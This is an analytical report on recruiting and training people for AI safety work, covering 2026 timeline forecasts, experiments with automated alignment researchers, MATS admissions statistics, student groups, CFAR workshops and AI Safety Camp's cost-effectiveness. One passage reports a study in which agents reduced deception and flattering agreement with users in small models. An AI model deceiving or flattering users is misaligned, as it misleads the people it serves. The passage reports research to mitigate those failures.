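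Her reply helps only if a year is short compared with the time left. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports the November forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. All the group's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By this they mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

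Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI causing perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large effect below 4%. Depending on the method, the group now expects the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. Someone who began a year of training in December 2026 would finish at about that time, with few or no years of ordinary research ahead.

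These forecasts change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that replaces human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change in August, and the sharp revision came in November. The group published that revision hurriedly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though it thought these very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions. A field-builder shouldn't plan around one date, but now needs a good reason to expect a slowdown before choosing a plan that produces results only after five years.

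An AI could meet the group's definition of a superhuman researcher without making people useless. A company might prefer AI researchers to people working without AI, but still get more from the two together. The important question for recruiting is which parts of the work AI does better, and several experiments in 2026 tested this.

### What automated researchers can do

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattering agreement with the user, in small open models. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each in about half an hour on one chip, and built on one another's results. The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour, including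 on tests the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten failures. They averaged 2.5 years of AI safety experience, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training chip, while the researchers received $150.

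The contest was uneven because the humans had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not test or revise it, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison, and note that researchers at the leading companies might have done better. Even so, the 28 participants seem similar to the people a successful fellowship produces. On problems where anyone can quickly score the results, another such researcher probably adds much less than the 0.7 in the invented example, because a mentor with a free afternoon could have agents do the work instead.

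Much of safety research can't be scored quickly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell good research proposals from bad ones. Experienced safety researchers scored proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers had a clear preference and strong confidence. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

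With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably. It also measures agreement with experts, not whether the research later succeeded. The experts agreed only about 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Human judgement is better than the models' on this test, but mainly where experienced people have discussed the question.

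Another test suggests where the models fall short. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models read the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers compared these with papers published in those areas in 2026. The models found the right tasks and general methods but rarely the concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI ones lower, especially on their chance of success. This fits with the success of Chen and colleagues' agents, which could try many approaches and keep the best, so they did not have to guess well the first time.

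In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the pseudonymous writer frmsaul (2026) expects people to keep choosing what to measure, working out how AI could cause harm and interpreting surprising results. This is a reason to want more good researchers, but only a weak reason to recruit beginners, who have had little time to develop the judgement this work requires. Experienced scientists from neighbouring fields may be better recruits, since they already have judgement and mainly need to learn the subject.

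Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, thinks that people in AI safety have very little of their impact through research and most of it by helping others understand AI and what is at stake. He also values tools that could help governments or companies coordinate. The commenter who worried about newcomers agreed that his own argument applies much less to policy and communications. He still thought that people who can't contribute to research would struggle to find mentors, because mentors would gain little from working with them.

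Habryka's view is hard to test, but non-research jobs do seem to be lasting longer than a simple reading of the forecasts suggests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI, one of the employers on Bergal's list, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. There may also soon be more jobs to fill. 80,000 Hours expected that an Anthropic stock-market listing could bring a surge of donations to AI safety, and the company went public in November 2026. People who can spend that money well or run new organisations would be useful immediately.

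For a funder in late 2026, these results favour programmes that produce useful people within months, particularly in policy, management and grantmaking, over long courses for future researchers. Policy recruits might also change how much time is left. Lifland and colleagues, whose forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, urgently call for one. If policy recruits helped bring it about, every other recruit would have more years of useful work.

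## Mapping the route from first contact to useful work

Organisers usually plan recruitment as a funnel, a series of stages with fewer people at each one. The conversion rate is the share of people at one stage who reach the next. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (Topaz, Covarrubias and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard route for researchers, from BlueDot through the ARENA, SPAR and MATS programmes to a junior research job.

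| Stage | Example | What people do there |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Harvard's AI Safety Student Team | Hear about the subject and meet others interested in it |
| Introductory course | BlueDot Impact | Study the main risks and proposed remedies online |
| Skills training | ARENA | Learn the programming that safety experiments need |
| Mentored research | SPAR, then MATS | Carry out a project under an experienced researcher, first part-time, then full-time |
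| Job | Redwood Research | Do direct work for a salary |

The later stages cost much more per person. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows work full-time for twelve weeks, receive $1,600 a week and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week.

### Finding the stage that limits output

The stage with the least room limits how many people complete the whole route. Suppose an introductory course trains 1,000 people a year, 200 of them are good enough for a research fellowship, and the fellowships have 100 places. If the course doubled in size, 400 suitable people would compete for the same 100 places, and the fellowships would turn away 300 of them instead of 100. Funding 50 more fellowship places would produce 50 more fellows, who would do useful work if employers had room for them.

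A low acceptance rate doesn't show where the bottleneck is, because a programme can reject 95% of its applicants for lack of places or for lack of suitable people. The organiser has to look at the applicants who only just missed out. If the programme would gladly have taken them, it needs more places. If it left places empty instead, it needs better applicants or better ways of recognising them. If its graduates can't find jobs, the bottleneck is at a later stage.

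AI safety shows signs of all these problems. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet often leave places unfilled. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* describes trained people who want safety jobs and can't find them. But a lack of awareness probably isn't limiting SPAR. Kairos, which runs it, received 6,000 applications for a round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Many of the additional applications were weak, though the number of strong ones also rose.

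### MATS admissions in summer 2026

The most detailed public record of one stage of the route is a May 2026 analysis of admissions to MATS's tenth cohort. It lists no author or publisher and appeared on a website other than MATS's. But it draws on private application records, mentors' ratings and an alumni survey, and recommends changes to the next admissions round, so it almost certainly comes from MATS or someone working for it. Its technical notes refer to an instruction file for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which suggests that an AI agent did much of the work.

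MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the main figures.

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Drew interest from at least one mentor | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Appeared on a mentor's ranking | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
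| Got an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

The tables are a better guide than the accompanying text, which contains errors. The text gives about 600 people reaching mentor review, but the table shows 804. The smaller figure probably covers only the "empirical" track, for people who want to run experiments on AI models. That track sent 638 applicants to mentors, and MATS elsewhere gives about 600 for it. Even 804 is uncertain, because another part of the analysis counts 1,059 people who had chosen mentors to apply to. The text also gives the computing infrastructure track higher pass rates than the empirical track at most stages, but the table shows lower rates at every stage.

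Mentors ranked 189 people, and MATS made offers to two thirds of them and put the other 63 on a waiting list. That suggests a modest shortage of places, although the mentors may have liked those 63 less. MATS has since moved to three cohorts a year to expand its capacity, which addresses the shortage more directly than attracting more applicants would.

### How MATS scored applications

The largest cut came before mentors saw anyone. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short, then graded the rest against written criteria. For the empirical track, MATS combined the grades into a score from 0 to 4:

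score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

The relevance factor is 1 for research experience that directly matches the mentors' work, 0.85 for an adjacent area and 0.60 for a distant one. A hypothetical applicant scores 3 for research, 2 for machine learning engineering, 4 for software engineering, and 3 each for mathematics and soft skills. Her technical execution score is 2.8, and her total is 2.93 if her research was directly relevant or 2.33 if it was distant. The average in mentor review was about 2.5, so the relevance factor alone could move her from well above average to below it.

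The score did identify most of the applicants mentors wanted. In the empirical track, MATS found that mentors ranked 29% of the top fifth of applicants by score and 1% of the bottom fifth. Still, about 22 of the 147 people they ranked came from the bottom three fifths. Most of these probably reached mentors by side routes, such as an exceptional coding score. Mentors ranked 5 of the 14 people who advanced because of their coding scores, and none of the 14 lowest scorers whom MATS had advanced in the ordinary way. The comparison is weak because the groups are so small, but side routes are an easy way to guard against errors in the score. MATS also found that the grade for machine learning engineering, which makes up half of the technical execution score, did not help predict mentors' choices once the other grades were known.

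The language model also advised each mentor on whether to consider each applicant. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the model had recommended advancing 97.7% of the applicant–mentor pairings that mentors later ranked. But it recommended advancing 91% of all pairings, so random advice at the same rate would have caught about 91% of the ranked ones. Mentors ranked only 3% of the pairings it recommended, against 0.7% of the others. They saw the advice before choosing, so it may have influenced them.

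Evidence from outside AI safety suggests that the effect of automated grades depends heavily on how an organisation uses them. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* found that a fully automated screen raised hiring success by about 11 percentage points, while the same algorithm made no difference when it only advised human evaluators, who often overrode it. Applicants also use language models. A detection program flagged at least one answer from 37% of the MATS applicants whose writing it checked, and MATS found that the flagged applicants did somewhat worse. These programs make mistakes, particularly with people who use AI to correct their English. MATS now forbids applicants to write any part of an application with a language model unless a form or test allows it.

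### What predicted good work

Choosing people whom mentors want is different from choosing people who will do good research. The best available measure of how well fellows do research is the ratings mentors gave them during the programme, which existed for earlier cohorts but not yet for the tenth. MATS compared these ratings with coding test scores and with the applications as a whole.

| Cohort | Coding test and admission (AUC) | Coding test and mentors' ratings (correlation) | Variance in ratings explained by application data |
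|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 26% |

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 means the test is no better than guessing. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* concludes that the test predicted who got in but not how well they did afterwards. MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

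The case against the test is weaker than it looks, because only admitted applicants have ratings. Someone admitted with a poor coding score probably had other strengths, which could offset the benefit of coding ability among fellows even if it matters among applicants generally. MATS still gives some empirical applicants a coding assessment of three to five hours.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* describes the figures in the last column as "under 25%", which is wrong for two of the three cohorts. But the predictive power is probably lower than the column suggests. The regressions covered only 55 to 67 fellows, and the later two used at least seven predictors. Seven random predictors would have explained more than a tenth of the variance in samples of that size. The 8% in the seventh cohort is roughly what chance would produce. Reviewers' judgement of an applicant's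 publication record was the most consistent predictor, and it also predicted later publications. The newer weighted score barely correlated with results on a separate work test designed by Anthropic, though only 87 people took the test, all of whom had already been selected.

The ratings are imprecise. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but MATS found that the scores mostly rose and fell together, as if each mentor had formed one general impression. MATS concludes that it can use applications to identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that making fine distinctions within the top fifth is largely guesswork.

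Attracting more applicants when places are full gives selectors more choice, so it can raise the quality of fellows, though it also adds rejections. If applicants' scores follow a bell curve and correlate with later performance at 0.5, doubling the number of applicants without changing their quality or the number of places would raise the average fellow's score by about 0.28 standard deviations and expected performance by half that, 0.14. MATS would get slightly better fellows but reject about 2,200 more applicants. The gain would be smaller if the new applicants were weaker, as many of SPAR's were.

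### Which roles are scarce

Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two executive directors, thinks the field lacks people who start organisations. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he wrote that mentor applications were growing by 50% a year and fellow applications even faster, while the research workforce was growing by only 25%. He blamed a shortage of founders and training programmes. He also thinks the field steers able people away from founding, because researchers tend to get more status, more pay and better access to offices and advisers. Kidd acknowledged that he is a founder himself and that he had less evidence than he would like.

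His growth figures suggest a limit after the application stage, but they don't show that more founders would remove it. Oliver Habryka, the main critic in the comments, said that large employers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can already absorb many recruits, though he thinks the consequences would often be bad. He wants more people to found organisations, provided that they understand the problem well and have shown it by writing in public or by working closely with someone who has. A safety organisation with a bad plan may not get the warning that a company with a bad product gets when it loses customers. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who mentors at MATS, likewise advised people to gain experience before founding anything, and struggled to think of a successful organisation without a highly experienced co-founder. Kidd agreed that strong researchers should found research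 organisations, but thought that founders of training or advocacy groups could learn on the job.

If Habryka and Nanda are right, the field is short of experienced founders, and praising founders to beginners will produce few of them. A funder could do more by helping an experienced researcher find a co-founder who likes running an organization.

Kidd and Habryka also disagreed about whether MATS fellows had improved. Kidd wrote that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had consistently risen. Habryka thought that the typical fellow had clearly become worse, and that about half could hardly explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. MATS found that mentors' average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth, which supports neither view. But the mentors changed, and Kidd noted a shift from theory to experiments, so steady ratings could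 hide a decline in the strategic understanding that Habryka values.

Topaz and colleagues argue that the largest shortage is of generalists, such as programme managers, grantmakers, chiefs of staff and founders. Drawing on conversations with about 30 senior leaders, they report that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five qualified applicants. They distinguish jobs that an outside professional can do, such as accounting and law, from jobs that they think require a good understanding of AI safety, such as running a fellowship. They claim that employers find generalists harder to hire than researchers, not that generalists are worth more.

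Topaz and colleagues, who work at Kairos and Constellation, published the argument to announce the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists. They don't name the employers, so nobody can check the vacancy figures. They also write that a few hundred people do non-research work, compared with a few thousand researchers. McAleese's 2025 count was about 500 non-technical and 600 technical staff. The two counts use different categories, but the imbalance may be much smaller than Topaz and colleagues think.

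Part of the shortage comes from how employers hire. If a job requires both knowledge of AI safety and a record of running things, few people will qualify until someone gives beginners a chance to acquire them. Commenting on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, one reader suggested that employers hesitate to take inexperienced operations staff because their mistakes can damage an organisation, while a junior researcher's bad project mostly wastes a mentor's time. The post's author had heard the same from organisations. The Generator Residency tries to provide that first chance, and *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes its first residents running workshops, supporting student groups and serving as chiefs of staff. MATS has added a track for founders and field-builders because, according to its *Founding & Field-Building*, there are more promising ideas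 than managers to carry them out.

A reader commenting on a training programme review by Sam Holton, of the research consultancy Arb Research, thought that the field's capacity depends largely on people who can choose and lead useful research projects, since many competent software engineers already want to join. Holton replied that a proper analysis would need a model of how students and mentors produce research together. Enough people are probably willing to mentor, since Kidd reported that MATS accepted only 27% of would-be mentors for its winter 2026 cohort, down from all of them in summer 2022. Either good research leads are much scarcer than volunteers, or MATS lacks the money, staff or space for more mentors.

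These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. The number of research leads limits how many newcomers can do useful research, and the number of founders and managers limits how many organisations can employ them. Which shortage matters more will differ between employers. A funder could find out by asking how many good candidates each recent vacancy attracted and how long it stayed open. The case for generalists is currently the strongest, because it rests on reports from employers and because AI seems likely to take over research tasks sooner than management, but it could weaken quickly as the new programmes produce graduates.

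### People who do not follow the route

Many people skip stages. MATS requires no previous experience in AI safety, and it found that the number of kinds of safety activity an applicant listed barely predicted whether a mentor would rank them (AUC 0.53). This suggests that organisers shouldn't require people to complete each programme in turn, though it doesn't show that experience is useless, because a weekend event counted the same as a year's research. Kairos identified about 80 people who took full-time safety jobs after its programmes, and many of them had no record of taking part in another organisation's programme.

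Some people attempt a stage more than once. About a quarter of the applicants to MATS's tenth cohort had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants, according to MATS. Some had probably improved in between, but people who came close the first time may also be more likely to try again. A funder who treats every rejection as permanent will therefore underestimate how many people eventually get through.

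Holton warns against comparing programmes at different stages of the funnel by their cost per researcher. Many people go to MATS after AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers work on projects in teams, so the two complement each other. If both count the same researcher as a success, adding their results counts that person twice. Closing the camp might also leave MATS with weaker applicants, a loss that would not appear in either programme's cost per researcher.

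### What happens to rejected applicants

Selection takes up applicants' time. MATS estimated that the first form for summer 2026 would take one to two hours. At that rate, the 2,077 people who received no offer spent a total of one to two working years on the form alone, before any tests or interviews. That is far less than the roughly 29 years of full-time work that 126 fellows do in twelve weeks each, but the rejected applicants get little of the benefit. Many applicants also fill in similar forms for several programmes. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, so programmes lose some promising people by chance.

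MATS encourages rejected applicants to try again, lets some of them reuse their earlier answers, and regularly accepts people who have applied several times. Reapplying makes sense for someone who narrowly missed a place, but mentors ranked only about one in seven returning applicants. Habryka recommends telling people as early as possible when they are unlikely to succeed, which would help them decide whether to try again. In the comments on *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, the author praised organisations whose rejection letters suggest courses and other resources. Such letters take little effort to write, but a course won't help someone who was already good enough and was rejected for lack of places.

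Kairos is testing a more ambitious remedy called Talent Commons, a database in which programmes share information about applicants and participants who consent. An employer could use it to find someone whom a fellowship had narrowly rejected, and Kairos hopes that it will eventually let people apply to several research programmes at once. One programme's mistaken judgement could also follow a person to every employer that uses the database. Candidates can see everything in their profiles, add to it and leave at any time, which reduces this risk. But if most employers come to rely on the database, candidates who leave could be harder to find.

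## Recruiting students through groups, workshops, camps and retreats

Student groups and short intensive events bring many newcomers into AI safety. In Coefficient Giving's 2023 career survey, respondents named university groups as a major influence more often than anything else. Groups involve students gradually through weekly dinners and readings, while workshops and retreats take their full attention for a few days. Many organisers use both, because they can find students in a group who might benefit from an event, and those students leave the event with contacts and plans.

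### A year in Harvard's student group

Students at Harvard founded the Harvard AI Safety Team, later renamed the AI Safety Student Team, in spring 2022. They had already spent a semester giving out books and holding dinners about threats to humanity's survival. They emailed the students they knew were interested in AI safety and followed up with each one, and nearly all joined. Members had to be considering a career in alignment but didn't need any particular background. After three months the group had more than 15 active members.

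The group met for two hours a week over dinner. Members spent about half the time silently reading a paper and the rest discussing it. Because they read at the meeting instead of as homework, busy students could come unprepared and everyone had done the reading before the discussion. Before most meetings, one founder messaged most members, especially those he thought might not come.

That autumn the group expanded with a sister group at MIT. The two groups, Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment, attracted over 230 applicants to an introductory reading programme and enrolled about 130 of them in 13 weekly discussion groups. Organisers advertised through the mailing lists of advanced mathematics and computer science courses, and asked members to invite their friends. They presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem and put less emphasis on its moral importance. All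 but one of the discussion leaders had done research on their group's topic. About 60 participants still attended near the end of the semester.

The organisers gave extra attention to students who were keen and technically strong. They introduced these students to researchers and invited many of them to one of two retreats. The retreats had 85 attendees, including guests from Redwood Research, OpenAI and Anthropic. The organisers also matched 20 students with research mentors, though this programme started late, in October. One organiser told students that some of the projects he offered were probably useless for alignment, and he thought they gained mostly practice from the programme.

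The two groups planned a programming bootcamp in January, between semesters, for students with little machine learning experience. The Harvard group has also run introductory reading groups in the summer, when many members leave for research jobs and fellowships. AISST (2024) reports that members released more than 24 papers and policy works in one summer, though the laboratories and fellowships that supervised them probably deserve much of the credit.

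Referral can be as simple as telling someone to apply. One of the career stories Bergal selected for her case for capacity-building is Gabriel Wu's. When Wu came to Harvard, it had no formal AI safety group, and he joined a few people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about threats to humanity's survival. Students from the Harvard AI Safety Team kept reminding him to apply for things, which he thinks made him much more likely to attend a bootcamp at Redwood. He then interned at Redwood and later got a job working on alignment at OpenAI.

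More than a dozen organisers each spent over ten hours a week on this work that autumn. That adds up to at least 1,500 hours in three months, or about three quarters of a working year. If a recruit is 70% as productive as an organiser and has 1.5 years of useful work ahead, one additional researcher would make up for that time. This estimate excludes visiting researchers' time and the cost of food, an office and two retreats.

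Other groups also lose many people early. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv describe a group at Georgia Tech that received over 160 applications in 2024–25 and ran an introductory programme with 16 cohorts of six to eight students. They estimate that fewer than 20% of participants, or at most about 25 people, became engaged members. But over 90% of the engaged members had taken the programme, so the organisers still think every group should run one.

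The Georgia Tech group struggled to find mentors for its members. No professor was actively interested in AI safety, and remote research programmes filled up quickly. The organisers are now trying a system in which faculty act as mentors and experienced students manage the projects. More than 30 students answered their first call, and six projects were running that summer.

### How Kairos supports groups

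Until 2025, Open Philanthropy paid many of the organisers directly. It then handed most of its funding for university AI safety groups to Kairos, because it wanted other organisations to run its small grants programmes. Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* describes the replacement, which combines money with advice. Groups without a legal entity get a payment card with a spending limit, so organisers no longer receive the group's money in their own bank accounts. The fellowship pays for anything from computing to pizza, and graduate students can apply for a stipend for their own time.

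Each organiser also gets a mentor who has usually run a student group for at least a year. In 2025 mentors had to be available for three weekly calls of an hour each. Experienced organisers who don't need a mentor can apply for money alone.

Pathfinder helps people who have already decided to run a group, while the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funded in 2026, looks for people who haven't. Its founders counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. They think many capable students hold back because founding a group takes a lot of time and means becoming "the AI safety person" on campus. The initiative advises the students it finds and plans to lend them experienced organisers for the first months.

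A group whose founder needed this much persuasion may not last. The Georgia Tech organisers advise every group to write down its contacts and routines, because its leaders will graduate. Funders should therefore check whether new groups are still active after the first change of leaders.

### Workshops, bootcamps and retreats

Several kinds of intensive event have recruited for AI safety.

| Type | Example | Participants | What they do |
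|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality workshop | CFAR's standard workshop | About 25 people from varied backgrounds | 4.5 days of classes on reasoning, with practice on their own problems |
| AI workshop | AI Risk for Computer Scientists | Programmers and others with technical skill | Four or five days of classes on reasoning and discussion of AI risk |
| Summer programme | ESPR, Atlas Fellowship | Teenagers | Classes and conversation away from home |
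| Technical bootcamp | MLAB, REMIX | People preparing for safety research | A few weeks of intensive programming |
| Research camp | AI Safety Camp | Newcomers, often with jobs or studies | About three months in an online team with a project |
| Career retreat | Icecone, Impact Generator | Invited newcomers and professionals | A few days of talks and conversation |

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches techniques for thinking and making decisions. One is the "trigger-action plan", in which people decide in advance what they will do when a particular event occurs. Workshops used to cost participants about $3,900. According to a CFAR retrospective by Anna Salamon, a longtime leader, about 1,900 people have attended a CFAR programme lasting at least 4.5 days. From 2012 to 2020 most of its donations came from people worried about AI, largely because it recruited for the Machine Intelligence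 Research Institute (MIRI).

In 2018 the two organisations began jointly running AI Risk for Computer Scientists. Roughly half the curriculum was on reasoning and half on alignment. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes days of classes, talks and walks at a former bed-and-breakfast on the Californian coast, with evening games and night hikes. MIRI looked for participants in communities whose style of thinking it considered suitable, such as functional programming. It paid all their expenses, including flights from anywhere in the world. The two organisations also ran an annual two-week summer programme that focused more on mathematics.

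CFAR ran the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) until 2019, when ESPR became independent. Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda attended at 17 or 18 and says it gave him ideas about ambition and clearer thinking, and friends in the community. For some years afterwards, he still expected to go into finance. Programmes for teenagers can therefore take a long time to show results, which counts against them if advanced AI will arrive soon. Recruiting minors also raises ethical questions that don't arise with adults.

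Redwood's bootcamps were much closer to job training, with MLAB teaching machine learning and REMIX teaching interpretability. Of the 329 respondents to Coefficient Giving's survey, only 7 listed either bootcamp among their main influences, 7 listed ESPR and 6 listed the Atlas Fellowship. These counts can't be used to rank the programmes, because such small programmes could have influenced a high share of their participants and still been listed by few respondents in a general survey.

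### How a few days could change a career

Bergal suspects that in-person events often lead people who had followed AI safety online in a detached way to take a career change seriously. At an event they meet people with safety jobs, see others their own age considering the same step, and may be offered something to do next. She also thinks events can work without being exceptionally good, whereas most writing reaches few readers.

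Max Nadeau's story fits this explanation. He had believed since high school that human-level AI was coming in his lifetime, but did not know that anyone worked on making it safe. At Harvard he met people who did, and in 2022 he went to Impact Generator, a small series of workshops in the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone there offered him a job as a teaching assistant at Redwood's bootcamp, and he stayed in the area for six weeks instead of the three days he had expected. The job led to an internship at Redwood and later to a post at Coefficient Giving.

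Ryan Kidd, who now helps run MATS, travelled from Australia to Icecone, a 2022 workshop on AI risk in Berkeley. He credits it with introducing him to leading researchers and funders, which helped him expand MATS. But he had already run a student group and taken an AI safety course, and he ranks the student group and a book, *The Precipice*, above Icecone.

Bergal says she cherry-picked these stories, which come from people whose work she values. They leave out people who attended the same events and did not change their plans. In both cases the event reached someone who was already interested, so it may only have started their career a year or two earlier. That could still be worth a lot if little time is left.

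### What CFAR's programmes achieved

CFAR's *Progress Report & Future Plans* (2019) covers almost two years of the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops. Twelve participants had gone on to technical safety jobs or internships, six of them at MIRI, though three of the twelve had already left those positions. CFAR thought the workshops had played a "non-trivial causal role" for nine of the twelve. The workshops ran six to nine times a year with about 15 participants each, so perhaps 170 to 260 people had attended. If so, about 5 to 7% moved into safety work, including 3 to 5% who did so partly because of the workshop.

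Participants may have given the workshops less credit than CFAR did. An earlier count in CFAR's *August Newsletter* listed eight participants who had found full-time safety jobs, roughly half of whom said the workshop had played a substantial role. The two figures use different standards, since a "non-trivial" influence can be quite small. CFAR also acknowledged in 2019 that neither its staff nor its participants could predict well what would have happened without the workshops.

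CFAR's broader figures are more impressive but harder to interpret. Of 66 technical alignment researchers at five leading organisations in 2019, 38 had attended a workshop, and CFAR judged that workshops had played a causal role in at least 15 of these careers. The field was so small then that many researchers would have come across CFAR anyway. CFAR (2017) had found, on a scale of its own, that AI programmes increased participants' expected impact about 3.3 times as much as ordinary workshops. Previous involvement in the community also predicted a high score, so the AI programmes may have done better partly because of whom they admitted.

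The workshops wore out the staff, who spent about a third of their workdays at them and little time getting better at their jobs. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left by the end of 2019, five said burnout was a substantial reason. The last AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops took place in early 2020, shortly before the pandemic, and MIRI had no plans for more in 2023. CFAR held no standard workshops between 2022 and November 2025.

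Salamon gives other reasons for not returning to the old model. She was frightened about AI and judged participants too much by whether they might do safety research, donate or spread the group's ideas, so she took too little interest in people with other skills and in what they could have taught her. She now thinks it's wrong to try to change people without letting them change you. The new workshops have part-time instructors and no longer aim to recruit for AI safety. CFAR has scheduled another for autumn 2026. Salamon doesn't yet know whether it can cover its costs without donors who want recruits.

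### AI Safety Camp and Arb Research's evaluation

AI Safety Camp began in 2018 and later moved online. In early 2024, it had 130 participants working on 26 projects, ranging from interpretability to copyright lawsuits. Anyone can apply to lead a project, including people with no reputation in the field. The organisers help the leads write a plan and require them to work on the project themselves. This saves the time of established mentors, whom MATS depends on.

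In 2023 the organisers commissioned an evaluation from Arb Research. Sam Holton led it and asked how many participants had become safety researchers but would not have done so otherwise. He used two methods because people with strong opinions are the most likely to answer a survey.

The survey went to participants from every camp, and 24 of about 249 (roughly 10%) replied. Four said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp didn't change the career of anyone who didn't reply, the conversion rate was 4 out of 249, or 1.6%.

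For the second method, Arb traced the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all online. Twenty-one had published work on AI or AI safety only after the camp, not counting their camp projects. Arb then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, and judged that 8 of the 101 had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. Holton estimated a conversion rate of 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence. He had expected to find almost no real changes of direction.

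The organisers had proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Holton assumed 100 participants. The cost per new researcher varies widely with the budget and conversion rate.

| Conversion rate | Cost per new researcher at $60,000 a year | Cost at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | $37,500 | $187,500 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 7.9% | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |

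Arb's summary gives $12,000 to $30,000. Arb gets this fairly narrow range by pairing the small budget with the low conversion rate and the large budget with the high one, which hides most of the uncertainty. For comparison, Arb found that grants for learning to do safety research cost about $53,000 per person per year, with no guarantee that the person joined the field.

The figure of 8 in 101 is the best part of the evidence, but sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The figure also depends on Arb's judgement of each career. There was no comparison group, and people who sign up for a research camp are already interested and might have published anyway. But counting publications misses people who went into policy or started organisations. Arb did not try to assess the quality of anyone's research.

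The evaluators were not fully independent. Arb Research disclosed that both its directors had attended the camp, and that it had invited them and the organisers to comment before publication. Holton worked separately and had no such ties. Critics of the camp still doubted that an evaluator would publish a harsh verdict on a paying client.

One reader objected that the camps differed too much in format and leadership to treat as a single programme. Holton agreed that this was a problem and said it was why he trusted the three online camps more. A former participant said the camp had mainly given him a "hero licence", or encouragement to believe that he could do the work. He guessed that this worked twenty times better in person, so results from online camps may not apply to residential ones. He also recalled that the 2018 camp had accepted about 80% of applicants, which makes a comparison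 with a selective programme like MATS misleading.

Another exchange shows how much the result depends on assumptions about recruits' later careers. Holton calculated that $1 million would buy 333 quality-adjusted research years (years of research weighted for factors such as the researcher's ability), assuming that each recruit cost $30,000 and did ten years of research. A reader pointed out that the method he was using counts each year as worth 20% less than the one before and gives engineers much less weight than scientists. With those adjustments, Holton's estimate fell to about 75, and he noted that a three-year delay before recruits started work would halve that figure.

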